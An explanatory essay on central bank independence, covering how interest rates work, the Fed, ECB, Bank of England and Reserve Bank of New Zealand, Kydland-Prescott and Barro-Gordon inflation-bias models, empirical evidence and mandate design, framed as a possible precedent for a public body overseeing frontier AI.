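# Central bank independence as a model for overseeing frontier AI

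## What an independent central bank is

A central bank issues a country's currency, sets its official short-term interest rate and keeps the accounts through which commercial banks pay one another. It is independent when elected politicians set it up by law, usually give it a goal such as low inflation, and let its officials set interest rates without orders from ministers. This arrangement became popular in the 1990s and has kept spreading, at least in law. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) scored the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and found a continuing rise in independence in both rich and poor countries.

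### Why the interest rate is a lever

Commercial banks, not the central bank, create most money. When a commercial bank lends someone £100, it credits £100 to the borrower's account. This money is new, and it disappears as the borrower repays the loan. According to 2019 figures in the Bank of England's *How is money created?*, bank deposits of this kind made up 79% of all money in the United Kingdom, and notes and coins only 3%. The other 18% were reserves, the balances that commercial banks hold in their own accounts at the central bank.

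The central bank influences interest rates through reserves. A borrower usually spends the £100, often by paying someone who banks elsewhere, and the lending bank must then transfer reserves to that other bank. The central bank decides what interest those reserves earn and what it charges banks that need to borrow more. If a bank can earn 4% overnight at the central bank without risk, it has little reason to lend to anyone else for less. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, uses rates like these to keep the federal funds rate (the overnight rate at which banks lend to each other) within a range a quarter of a percentage point wide. "Setting interest rates" is shorthand, because the central bank controls only a few rates. Markets determine the rest, which tend to follow those few, though mostly less than one for one.

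The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes how changes in interest rates affect the economy. Higher rates lead people to borrow less for houses and cars, and firms to borrow less for plant and equipment. They also attract foreign money, which raises the value of the dollar and makes exports more expensive abroad and imports cheaper at home. Spending on domestic goods falls, firms hire fewer workers, and there is less upward pressure on prices. Lower rates have the opposite effects, creating more jobs in the short run but increasing the risk of inflation.

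A central bank can also buy bonds with newly created reserves, a practice known as quantitative easing. The Fed did this after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and its balance sheet almost doubled to $8.9 trillion. *Money creation in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) concludes that commercial banks create most of the money, but how much they create ultimately depends on the central bank's policy.

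Monetary policy is a lever, meaning an instrument whose use decides outcomes for everyone. Nobody with a mortgage, a wage or savings can opt out of its effects. A government that controlled it directly could overstimulate the economy before an election, and most arguments for giving control to someone else are based on that worry.

### Four central banks

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, dates from 1913 and consists of twelve regional banks under a Board of Governors in Washington. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, has twelve voting members (the seven governors and five of the regional bank presidents). Congress requires the committee by law to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates.

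The European Central Bank makes monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. A treaty between governments gives it the task of keeping prices stable. The protections for its independence include single eight-year terms for members of its Executive Board (ECB, 2017).

The Bank of England was a private company for more than 250 years, until the UK government nationalised it in 1946. Since May 1997 it has set interest rates itself, through a committee that meets eight times a year, to hit a 2% inflation target that the government chooses.

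The Reserve Bank of New Zealand gained its independence under a 1989 law, earlier than most central banks, and now operates under a 2021 law that replaced it. According to the bank's *Introduction to the Monetary Policy Handbook*, the finance minister sets an inflation target, currently 1 to 3% over the medium term, in a document called the remit, and a committee of five to seven people decides how to meet the target.

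### Independent to do what?

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) introduced the distinction between goal independence and instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence when it can choose its own objective, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose how to pursue an objective, whoever set it. New Zealand's bank had instrument independence but not goal independence. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither, except over some technical decisions.

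Central banks differ in how much say they have over their goals. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target. The US Congress specified only "stable prices", and the Fed decided in 2012 that this meant 2% inflation. Congress still chose the Fed's goal, but the Fed has more room to interpret it than the Bank of England has to interpret its own. A mandate is an objective that the law gives to an independent body and against which others can judge it.

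Debelle and Fischer argued that politicians should set the goal and the central bank should choose the means. Debelle held to that position in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, written twenty years after the Bank of England gained control of interest rates, and called accountability the bedrock of the arrangement in a democracy. Accountability here means a duty to explain decisions to a body that can question them and impose consequences. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, complain that writers on the subject tend to equate accountability with transparency, and argue that it should include an ability to sanction a bank that misses its objectives. The complaint seems fair, since a governor can be fully transparent about a failure to a committee that has no power to act on it.

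A central bank's legal independence, which is what the statute grants, can differ from its actual independence, which is how freely it acts. Debelle and Fischer warned in 1994 that most indices measure legal independence. This matters when interpreting the trend in central bank laws. IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, cites Romelli's count that legal reforms after 2016 raised independence in 35 cases and lowered it in 7. Such a count would not include informal pressure, such as a president telephoning the governor every week. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Fed's independence also rests on culture and norms, which can shift when the leadership changes even if the law does not.

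### Secrecy, private ownership and freedom from law

Three things commonly pass for independence and are separate from it.

An independent central bank can still be open about its decisions. New Zealand's rate-setters must publish a summary record of each meeting, with the options they discussed, any material differences of view and an unattributed record of any vote. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes and audited accounts, and its officials testify before Congress. Central banks keep some information confidential, partly because a trader could make a great deal of money by learning of a rate decision early. That justifies controlling what they disclose and when, but it does not excuse officials from explaining their decisions.

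Private ownership causes more confusion, especially about the Fed, because official descriptions disagree. The San Francisco Fed's *Is the Federal Reserve a privately owned corporation?* (2003) begins its answer with "Yes and no". An archived answer from the Federal Reserve in Washington says that nobody owns the Fed. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about President Trump's attempt to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook, describes the twelve regional banks as privately owned and operated.

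Private banks own stock in the Federal Reserve, but they do not run it the way shareholders run a company. Commercial banks that join the system must buy the stock, which pays a dividend that Congress fixed by statute. Most of what the Fed earns beyond its expenses goes to the Treasury. Stockholders may choose two-thirds of the directors of the regional banks, and those boards choose the regional presidents, subject to approval from Washington. Because the presidents hold five of the twelve votes on interest rates, private banks have some indirect influence over monetary policy, which is odd and fair to criticize. Britain shows more clearly that public ownership and independence are separate. The state bought the Bank of England in 1946 but did not let it set interest rates until 1997.

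An independent central bank has only the freedom that the law gives it. The San Francisco Fed describes the Fed as independent only in the sense that nobody in the executive branch has to ratify its decisions. Congress set the Fed's goals and could change them. It could also let presidents dismiss governors at will, as the Supreme Court majority pointed out. In Europe, the protection is in a treaty, which ranks above ordinary legislation. Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars the ECB and the national central banks from seeking or taking instructions from governments or EU institutions. The ECB can go to the European Court of Justice to enforce this, so its independence depends on courts and treaties as much as any agency's depends on its statute.

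In *Central Bank Independence* (2026), Wilkins, who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, defines independence as the freedom to use a set of tools grounded in law to pursue a mandate that comes from the public. She says this freedom is "not a technocratic blank cheque" and must come with hard accountability.

### Custodians and overseers

In monetary policy, the central bank controls the policy tools directly, which makes it a custodian. Most central banks also examine commercial banks, set rules for how much risk they may take and order them to fix problems. In this second role the central bank is an overseer, because the commercial banks make the loans and take the risks. The Fed, the Bank of England and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand each do both jobs, often under the same leadership.

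The case for independence is stronger, or at least better worked out, for setting interest rates than for keeping the financial system stable. Inflation figures come out frequently, so people can see within a year or two whether a central bank is missing its target. Wilkins contrasts this with financial stability, where there are several objectives, they are probabilistic, and success often means that a crisis did not happen. Debelle similarly argues that people agree 2008 was financial instability but find it much harder to agree on what stability is. An elected government can hardly set a goal and leave others to pursue it if nobody can say what the goal is. Regulatory choices are also more openly political, because a rule that makes banks safer may make credit scarcer for some borrowers. The Congressional Research Service accordingly calls the link between independence and good outcomes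 "less clear cut" in regulation.

Weaknesses in a bank can take years to surface, so a supervisor under pressure will be tempted to overlook them and leave the losses to a successor. Wilkins treats this as a reason why supervisors still need independence. They need it from the banks as well as from politicians, a problem that officials who set interest rates face to a lesser degree.

Governments have begun to treat monetary policy differently from financial stability and bank regulation. New Zealand's finance minister sets a numerical target for inflation. For financial stability, the government issues a separate remit listing its priorities, which the Reserve Bank of New Zealand must take into account. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their rules to the White House for review but exempted the Fed's monetary policy, which implied that the order covered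 its bank regulation. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the two can be kept separate in practice, because the same governors are responsible for both.

### From the Bank of North America to the Federal Reserve

In the United States, the argument over who should control the creation of money is older than the Constitution, and at first independence did mean private control. Chief Justice Roberts recounts this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion. The Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless, and in 1780 George Washington wrote to Congress that he feared a mutiny. Congress responded by putting the power to create money beyond its own reach. It set up the Bank of North America, which was owned partly by the government and partly by private investors. The directors had the public task of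 maintaining a sound national currency, but they answered only to the private stockholders. The bank accepted state charters in 1782, and its national charter lapsed in 1789.

Alexander Hamilton urged Congress to charter a successor on similar lines. Such a bank, he wrote, had to be "under a private not a public Direction". If the government ran it, people would suspect politicians of manipulating it, and the suspicion would do most damage in an emergency, when the country needed the bank's credit to be sound. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and let it expire in 1811. Severe financial instability after the War of 1812 changed some minds, including that of President Madison, who had strongly opposed the bank. Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816. The president appointed five of its 25 directors.

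Andrew Jackson objected to this, and in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter, refusing "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful" at the expense of farmers, mechanics and labourers. Voters re-elected him easily, and the bank did not survive.

The country then went some eighty years without a central bank and suffered panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. The last began when speculators failed to corner the copper market. Two banks collapsed, and the panic spread, eventually bringing down some 2,000 firms and 130 banks. The country had no lender of last resort, an institution that lends to sound banks when they run short of cash. Roberts puts much of the blame for these crises on Jackson. This reading is debatable, and he cites only one book for it, but it helped the majority argue that the Fed's independence belongs to a national tradition. Four of the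 nine justices dissented from the decision.

The Federal Reserve, which Congress created in 1913 and restructured in 1933 and 1935, drew on both camps. Commercial banks hold the stock of the regional banks, as Hamilton might have liked, but the president nominates and the Senate confirms the members of the board that oversees them. The board's independence from politics now comes from 14-year terms and a rule that the president may remove a governor only for cause, rather than from stockholders.

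Hamilton feared that a government would misuse control over money, and Jackson feared that a privileged few would. People who worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, tend to have both fears. A handful of companies train these systems, so a few insiders control a powerful technology that affects people who had no say in it. Giving a government direct control would remove that problem, but officials could then use the systems against their opponents or to keep themselves in power. An independent central bank appeals as a model mainly because it is a working example of a public body that elected politicians create and instruct but do not run day to day. Companies would still train and run the AI systems, though, so a public body for AI would probably start out as an overseer, the role for which central banking offers the less settled precedent.

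## Why governments give the power away, and whether it works

Hamilton wanted to keep politicians from controlling money because he expected them to abuse it. The modern case for central bank independence is that even a government that wants exactly what its citizens want, and understands the economy well, will produce too much inflation if it is free to choose whatever policy looks best at the time.

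### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with a flood plain. Society would be better off with no houses there, but once enough people have built them, it makes sense to protect the houses with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but people can work out that it will change its mind once there are enough houses. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The government does the best thing available at each step and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

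Economists call this time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce is no longer the best to carry out once people have relied on it. Patents pose the same problem. Once an inventor has developed a product, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but a government that allowed this would soon see few new inventions. According to the background paper for the 2004 economics Nobel Prize, which Kydland and Prescott shared, the problem affects many policy decisions, including those on tax rates and monetary policy.

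The problem arises even when the policymaker is far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott allowed theirs to weigh the effects of each decision on the entire future. But people act today on what they expect later policymakers to do, and nothing makes those later policymakers take that into account. The familiar worry about a boom before an election is different, because it requires a politician who puts re-election ahead of the country.

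Applied to inflation, the argument has five premises.

1. Inflation that people did not expect raises employment for a while, and inflation that they did expect does not.
2. The government would like more employment than the economy settles at by itself.
3. Workers and firms agree wages and prices before the government chooses its policy.
4. They understand what the government wants and can predict what it will do.
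5. Nothing stops the government from going back on an announcement.

The reasoning behind the first premise is that workers who expect 3% inflation may settle for a 3% pay rise. If inflation turns out to be 6%, their labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more of it. If the workers had expected 6%, they would have asked for a 6% rise, and firms would have had no extra reason to hire.

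Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explained why even a government with the public's interests at heart might want more employment than people choose, as the second premise assumes. They argued that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some work that would be worth doing, so the public itself would welcome a boost to employment. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt, which they said gives the government a second motive to create it. The US public debt in 1981 was around $1 trillion, so one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly as much as it earned from creating money in a whole year.

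### The model

Barro and Gordon measured how badly policy turns out with a loss, which the government tries to keep as small as possible:

L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πe)

Here π is inflation and πe is the inflation that people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation, scaled by a. Because π is squared, going from 4% to 5% does more harm than going from zero to 1%. The second term is the benefit of surprising people with higher inflation, and b is the benefit from each point of surprise. Barro and Gordon assumed that inflation is harmful, though they admitted that economists had no very convincing explanation of why it is so harmful.

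The government chooses inflation, π, after people have formed their expectations, πe, so it treats πe as fixed. Per unit of extra inflation, the cost rises by aπ and the benefit by b. The government raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. This does not depend on πe, so b/a is the government's best choice whatever people expect.

The public can do the same calculation, so people expect inflation of b/a. The surprise is then zero, the second term of the loss vanishes, and the inflation itself leaves a loss of b²/2a.

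With a = 1 and b = 4, inflation is 4% and the loss is 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, and people believed it, the loss would be 0. Employment is the same in both cases, so the country gains nothing from the 4% inflation.

Announcing a zero target does not solve this. If people believe the announcement and expect zero inflation, the government can choose 4% and get a loss of −8, which is better than keeping its word. If people do not believe it and expect 4%, but the government delivers zero anyway, the loss is 0 − 4 × (0 − 4) = 16. This is the worst outcome of all, and twice as bad as giving in, because inflation below what people expected puts some of them out of work.

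Concern for its reputation may not stop a government from breaking a promise of zero inflation, even though it will have to face the same public again. Barro and Gordon supposed that people whom the government has deceived expect 4% inflation in the next period and trust it again after that. A government that breaks its promise therefore gains 8 now and loses 8 next period. If it cares even slightly less about the next period than about this one, it will cheat, so nobody believes the promise.

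A less ambitious promise can be credible. If the government values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). In the example, this is about 0.2% when δ is 0.9 and 1.3% when δ is 0.5. These figures depend on how long people distrust the government after it breaks a promise, which Barro and Gordon assumed. The conclusion that more patient policymakers can credibly promise lower inflation is more robust. A minister who faces an election next spring is probably not patient, which is one reason to prefer an official with a long term in office.

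The values of a and b are arbitrary, so the example cannot show how large the loss is in practice. Rogoff (2023), in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, estimated it by putting the same inability to commit into a standard model in which firms change prices only occasionally. When firms gained more power over their prices, or when something such as a tax widened the gap between what work is worth and what it pays, the central bank let long-run inflation rise. The harm was large compared with the harm under an inflation target. This estimate depends on the model being roughly right.

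### A conservative banker, a contract and an override

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules, which is not the same as creating an independent central bank. The people who write a rule cannot foresee everything. *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (Rogoff, 2021) gives the example of the economist Milton Friedman's proposal to fix the growth rate of the money supply in the US Constitution. Changes in how people make payments later made the demand for central bank money extremely unstable, and a constitutional rule would have been hard to undo.

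Flexibility matters most after a supply shock, an event such as a jump in oil prices that both raises inflation and lowers output. The central bank can only choose how much of the damage comes as higher inflation and how much as lost output. A good policy would therefore keep inflation low on average but let it rise somewhat after a bad shock.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed handing monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such an official is less tempted to create surprise inflation, so both expected and actual inflation are lower. After a shock, though, the official does too little to protect jobs.

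An example with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. Society cares equally about meeting its inflation and output targets, and the loss from missing either one rises with the square of the miss. Its output target is 4% above the normal level. Each year brings either a bad supply shock, which would cut output by 4% if inflation did not change, or a good one, which would raise it by the same amount. The table omits a part of the loss that is the same in every row.

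| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Extra inflation after a bad shock | Output lost after a bad shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official who shares society's preferences | 4% | 2 points | 2% | 12 |
| An official who gives output a third of the weight that society does | 1.3% | 1 point | 3% | 5.9 |
| An official who ignores output | 0% | none | 4% | 8 |
| An official who shares society's preferences and pays a penalty of 4 for each point of inflation | 0% | 2 points | 2% | 4 |

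The moderately conservative official in the second row does better than both the one who shares society's preferences and the one who ignores output. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal official puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

Rogoff had trouble publishing the idea. Referees objected that an independent central bank is only a "superficial veil" that a government can strip away whenever it likes. He answers that creating such a bank sets up friction and barriers that may be enough. A legislature can repeal the bank's independence, as the referees said, but repeal takes time and happens in public, whereas a minister who controlled interest rates could cut them in an afternoon to create surprise inflation.

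The last row of the table is a proposal from *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995). The government appoints an official with ordinary preferences, rather than unusual ones, and reduces the official's rewards as inflation rises. The penalty is the same for every extra point of inflation, so it exactly cancels the constant temptation to inflate without changing how the official responds to shocks. Average inflation falls to zero and the official still cushions the economy in bad years, which makes this the best of the four arrangements.

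In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh explained that a simple penalty on inflation works only if the central bank otherwise shares society's preferences. If the bank cares about inflation alone, the penalty cannot restore its concern for jobs. The contract also needs someone to enforce it. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that contracts merely move the problem from the central bank to the government. A government that can commit itself to a contract could presumably have committed itself to low inflation. Walsh replied, much as Rogoff did, that institutions are harder to change than policies, particularly if the change needs a supermajority or a public announcement. A rule that dismisses the governor when inflation passes a set level could serve the same purpose as the penalty, and the threat would be believable as long as other candidates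 wanted the job.

New Zealand came closest to trying this. Under a law that took effect in February 1990, the finance minister and the governor agreed on a written inflation target of 0 to 2%, and the governor could be dismissed for missing it. The agreements allowed for misses caused by changes in import prices, export prices or indirect taxes, or by natural disasters or livestock disease. These are nearly all supply shocks, so the agreements gave the governor the flexibility recommended in the theory.

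*Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, by the Swedish economist Lars Svensson, showed that an inflation target could replace the penalty. If the temptation adds 4 points to inflation, the government can set the bank's target 4 points below the rate the government wants. The bank would then overshoot its official target by 4 points on average, indefinitely, and it is hard to imagine a parliament tolerating that. There are few real examples of deliberately low targets or of performance pay for governors.

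In Walsh's model, a conservative central banker who can choose the bank's goal makes low inflation the sole objective and gives no weight to unemployment, however much the public cares about it and however strongly interest rates affect it. This supports Debelle and Fischer's view that politicians should set the goal.

Susanne Lohmann suggested in 1992 that the government keep Rogoff's conservative official but retain a power to overrule the official, with a penalty for using it. After a small shock, overruling is not worth the penalty, and the official acts freely. After a very large one, the government would rather take the penalty than accept the lost output. The official anticipates this and gives way just enough that the government has no reason to overrule. The government therefore never has to use the power, but the power still changes policy after very large shocks. The penalty must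 be neither trivial nor prohibitive. Without one, the government would overrule the official every year and inflation would return to 4%. Some countries have written override powers into their central bank laws.

Other economists have proposed a rule with an escape clause, which suspends the rule after a shock above a certain size. Rogoff thinks central banks should have used such a clause in 2008, and that their slowness to do so made the recession deeper and longer. But someone has to decide when a shock is large enough, and a government tempted to inflate would count too many shocks as large.

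The bias can also be towards too little inflation. When interest rates are near zero, a central bank cannot cut them much further, so it would like people to expect higher inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. Promising higher inflation has no effect if people doubt that the bank will allow it later. A conservative banker would be little help with this problem, because people already trust such a person to keep inflation down. In *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, Persson and Tabellini (2024) combined this problem with the older one and found that a central bank that cannot commit to future policy can produce inflation that is too low as well as too high. In principle, the best contract penalises inflation in some circumstances and rewards it in others. They recommend somewhat higher inflation targets, though not much higher, and say that designing accountability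 for inflation is at least as important as finding better policy rules.

### Do central bankers feel the temptation?

Alan Blinder, who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, wrote afterwards that he had never seen or felt the temptation that the model describes. On his account, central bankers do not try to push employment above the level they think sustainable. In the model, this means b is zero, so there is no inflation bias and no need for commitment. McCallum argued that a central bank that understands the model can refrain from trying to surprise people, since it knows that trying every year gains nothing.

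Blinder's testimony is good evidence about the Fed in the 1990s but weaker evidence against independence, because the Fed was already independent and presidents had appointed its governors partly for their views on inflation. A finance minister with the same power might behave differently. McCallum's point has a logical gap, because the bank can still gain from a surprise this year, whatever it plans to do next year. But people often stick to a policy out of habit or professional pride, and the model includes neither.

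If the two are right, the case for independence has to rest mainly on a simpler argument, that ministers would use interest rates to win votes. That argument is less elegant and assumes politicians are less public-spirited than the government in the model, but many people will find it easier to believe.

Adam Posen, writing in 1993 and 1995, doubted that laws granting independence were effective by themselves. He argued that a central bank can resist a government only if a powerful group supports it. That group, he said, is the financial sector, which tends to dislike inflation. Where banks and investors have political influence, the country gets both an independent central bank and low inflation, and the law may add little. On this view, another country could copy the statute of Germany's Bundesbank word for word and see no change in its inflation. Posen's account also raises a question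 of democratic theory, namely whose interests an independent bank serves.

### Scoring the law

To test any of this, economists need to measure independence. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti built an index that many later researchers have extended. They read the central bank laws of 72 countries and scored sixteen features, each from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, and one of less than four years scores 0. The index is a weighted average of these scores. Rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal count for 20%, authority over policy for 15%, the bank's objectives for 15%, and limits on lending to the government for 50%.

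In 2016, Ana Carolina Garriga extended this approach to 182 countries, covering 1970 to 2012. Romelli's index, the source of the data on the century-long trend in central bank laws, uses a longer list of 42 criteria and adds the bank's finances and reporting duties.

The scoring involves judgment, so the scores are less precise than they look. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports doubts about how researchers turn legal provisions into numbers. For instance, it is not obvious why lending limits should count two and a half times as much as the rules on hiring and firing the governor.

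The index's treatment of objectives matters more. A bank whose law names price stability as its only goal scores higher than one that must also pursue employment, even if ministers have no more power over one than the other. The index therefore measures partly how free the central bank is and partly how conservative its instructions are. Among rich countries, limits on lending and the priority of price stability have been closely linked to low inflation. A correlation between the whole index and inflation may thus show that central banks told to fight inflation do so, which is less surprising than a link between independence itself and low inflation.

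The indices also miss how independent central banks are in practice. Cukierman and his colleagues therefore counted how often governors lost their jobs, reasoning that frequent replacements suggest a government that gets its way. In poorer countries this count tracked inflation better than the legal score did. But high inflation can also get a governor sacked, so the link may partly reflect inflation causing turnover.

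### What the evidence shows

The best-known test, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), compared sixteen OECD countries. Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but there was little evidence that political control affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook version of the paper's scatterplot, shows average inflation for 1955 to 1988.

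Many readers took this to mean that independence lowers inflation without harming the real economy. The result fits Kydland and Prescott's prediction that a country could have less inflation without more unemployment, but it fits Rogoff's conservative banker less well. A central bank that neglects output after supply shocks should make output more variable, and Alesina and Summers found little sign of this. Perhaps the independent banks were not especially conservative, or the effect was small. With sixteen countries, even a moderate effect would have been easy to miss, so the study is weak evidence that there was none.

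The link with inflation has problems too. From 1955 until the early 1970s, most of these countries fixed their currencies to the dollar. A central bank with a fixed exchange rate has to keep its interest rates roughly in line with those of the country it is tied to, however independent it is by law. About half of the period therefore provides little evidence about the effects of independence. The Congressional Research Service lists this mixing of exchange-rate regimes as one of the research's weaknesses.

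It also warns that such studies may have found the immediate cause of low inflation but missed the underlying one. Voters who hate inflation may elect governments that both keep it low and protect the central bank. Taking away the bank's independence in such a country might then change little, as might granting it in a country whose voters tolerate inflation more. The same correlation across countries would appear whether the law lowers inflation or voters' preferences produce both the law and the low inflation. Low inflation could even lead to independence, since governments may find it easier to give up control of interest rates once inflation has stopped being a problem.

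Researchers have tried to deal with this by adding more countries and accounting for their other differences. In 1997, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron studied inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994, after the fixed exchange rate system had broken down. Once they allowed for openness to trade, political instability and governments' need for revenue, legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries. Cukierman had already found that the link between legal independence and lower inflation disappeared when he combined rich and poor countries. These results undercut the claim that a law is enough by itself to lower inflation. They are less damaging to the case for independence in practice, because in many poorer countries the statute was a bad guide to how the central bank behaved, and an unreliable measure makes a real effect harder to detect.

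Following one country over time is more informative than comparing Germany with Italy, because a country's laws can change quickly while its history and political culture change slowly. Masciandaro and Romelli (2018), in *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil*, built indices for this purpose, tracking central bank independence in 65 countries from 1972 to 2014. But the timing of reforms is not random. A government may rewrite its central bank law as part of a programme that also cuts its deficit, opens the country to trade and adopts an inflation target, and any of these could bring inflation down.

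Britain shows how hard it is to separate the effect of independence from the effect of an inflation target. It adopted a target in 1992, but ministers kept setting interest rates until the Bank of England became independent five years later. Anyone who credits independence with Britain's low inflation has to explain why inflation was already low in those years. A defender could answer that the target would not have lasted without independence, but this can't be checked directly because the Bank did become independent.

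Rogoff is much more confident. In 1992, 45 countries had inflation above 40%, and by 2019 it was low almost everywhere. He accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped, but thinks the timing of each country's success leaves "little question" that independence mattered most by far. The timing is suggestive, but inflation targeting, freer trade and a general revulsion against the inflation of the 1970s spread at overlapping times with independence, which makes their effects hard to separate. The evidence that independence was one cause of the decline is stronger than the evidence that it was by far the most important.

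Persson and Tabellini show that inflation in the United States, Britain, the euro area and Sweden had settled near 2% but rose sharply after the pandemic, even though all four have independent central banks. Independence therefore does not guarantee against a few years of high inflation. This does not refute the theory, which concerns average inflation and allows for increases after supply shocks.

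In 2008 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson offered an explanation for why results vary so much between countries. They grouped countries by how tightly courts, legislatures and other institutions constrain the people in power. A new central bank law did little where constraints were weak, because rulers could ignore it, or where they were strong, because governments were not abusing monetary policy much to begin with. Inflation fell most in the countries between these extremes. In some of those countries government spending rose after the reform, which suggests that politicians who could no longer buy support with easy money used public spending instead.

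## Narrow and broad mandates

A central bank scores higher on indices of independence if stable prices are its only goal, but lawmakers may reasonably want it to pursue other goals too. A narrow mandate has one objective that ranks above any others and that outsiders can measure, while a broad mandate has several objectives and leaves the institution to decide how to trade them off. Most real mandates fall in between.

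### What the laws require

Article 127(1) of the EU treaty makes price stability the European Central Bank's primary objective. The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not endanger price stability. The treaty does not set a numerical inflation target, and the ECB itself decided that price stability means 2% inflation over the medium term.

In the Federal Reserve Reform Act of 1977, the US Congress listed employment and stable prices as goals without ranking or weighting them. The Fed published its 2% inflation target only in 2012. The Dispatch's *Why the Fed picked 2% as an inflation target* (2026) describes the disagreement behind the delay. By 1996 Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, thought 2% was about right, but he wanted to keep the number private because he feared that the Fed would make worse decisions just to avoid having to explain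 a miss. Ben Bernanke, who eventually published the target, wanted people to be able to ask the Fed why it was missing the target.

Under a 1998 law, the Bank of England must keep prices stable and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The chancellor (the British finance minister) defines price stability every year in a published remit. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below 2%, the only automatic consequence is that the governor must write the chancellor an open letter explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it and how long it will take.

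Officials with a mandate like this can still respond to unemployment, because a weak economy tends to lower inflation. In his *Report to the Treasury Committee* (2026), for example, the governor, Andrew Bailey, treated subdued growth and a weakening job market as reasons inflation might end up too low.

New Zealand began with perhaps the narrowest mandate of the four, a 0 to 2% inflation target agreed under its 1989 law, and has since changed its mandate most often. A Labour-led government added an employment objective in 2019, and housing considerations were also added and later removed. The National-led government that took office in late 2023 made inflation the bank's sole objective again. Labour then promised to restore the employment objective if it won the November 2026 election. EconoTimes' *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says* (2026) reports a preliminary count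 that gave the governing parties 67 of 131 seats, which makes a change less likely. But one of those parties is New Zealand First, whose leader, Winston Peters, favoured restoring the objective, according to interest.co.nz's *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'*.

The OECD warned in May 2026 that changing the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's framework this often makes policy less predictable and mistakes more likely (The Business Times, *RBNZ's frequent remit adjustments risk policy error, OECD warns*, 2026). Nobody can rely on a goal for long if politicians choose a new one after every election.

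### An oil shock under four mandates

These differences matter most when the goals conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jump in oil prices takes inflation from 2% to 5% and unemployment from 4% to 6%. If the central bank raises interest rates sharply, inflation returns to 2% within a year but unemployment peaks at 8%. If it raises them gently, unemployment peaks at 6.5% but inflation takes three years to come down.

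| Mandate | What officials would have to do |
|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Put price stability first. They could take the gentle path only if three years still counts as the medium term. |
| Federal Reserve | Weigh 1.5 points of unemployment against two more years of high inflation. The law permits either path. |
| Bank of England | Bring inflation back to 2%, write to the chancellor, and defend whichever pace they choose. |
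| New Zealand's 1990 agreement | Let the direct effect of dearer oil pass, and stop it from spreading to wages and other prices. |

In a law review note summarised in The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?*, Ben Dinovelli argues that the Fed's legal task is to regulate credit, so it should fight only inflation caused by credit and leave supply shocks alone. This distinction is hard to apply because workers whose fuel bills have risen ask for higher pay, and after a year of this, no statistic can cleanly separate the inflation caused by oil from the rest.

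A shock of this kind followed the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026. The ECB had raised rates by the start of July, while the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada were more reluctant because their economies were weak, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Fed's Warsh vows to 'disappoint' anyone who thinks he will tolerate inflation*. The mandates of the ECB and the Bank of England both put price stability first, so their wording does not explain why the two banks acted differently. The Fed, which has two unranked goals, tightened policy in September. Unemployment was about 4%, so its goals barely conflicted.

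Australia and New Zealand look like a better comparison. ACTU's *A comparison of labour market and macroeconomic outcomes* (2026), a submission from Australia's trade union federation, argues that Australia's central bank protected jobs after the pandemic, New Zealand's did not, and inflation followed much the same path in both countries. It estimates that 145,000 more Australians would be out of work if Australia had followed New Zealand. The unions were arguing against a rate rise at the time. New Zealand's government was also cutting spending. A bigger problem with blaming the single objective is that New Zealand's central bank still had an employment objective when it raised its rate to the 5.5% peak in May 2023.

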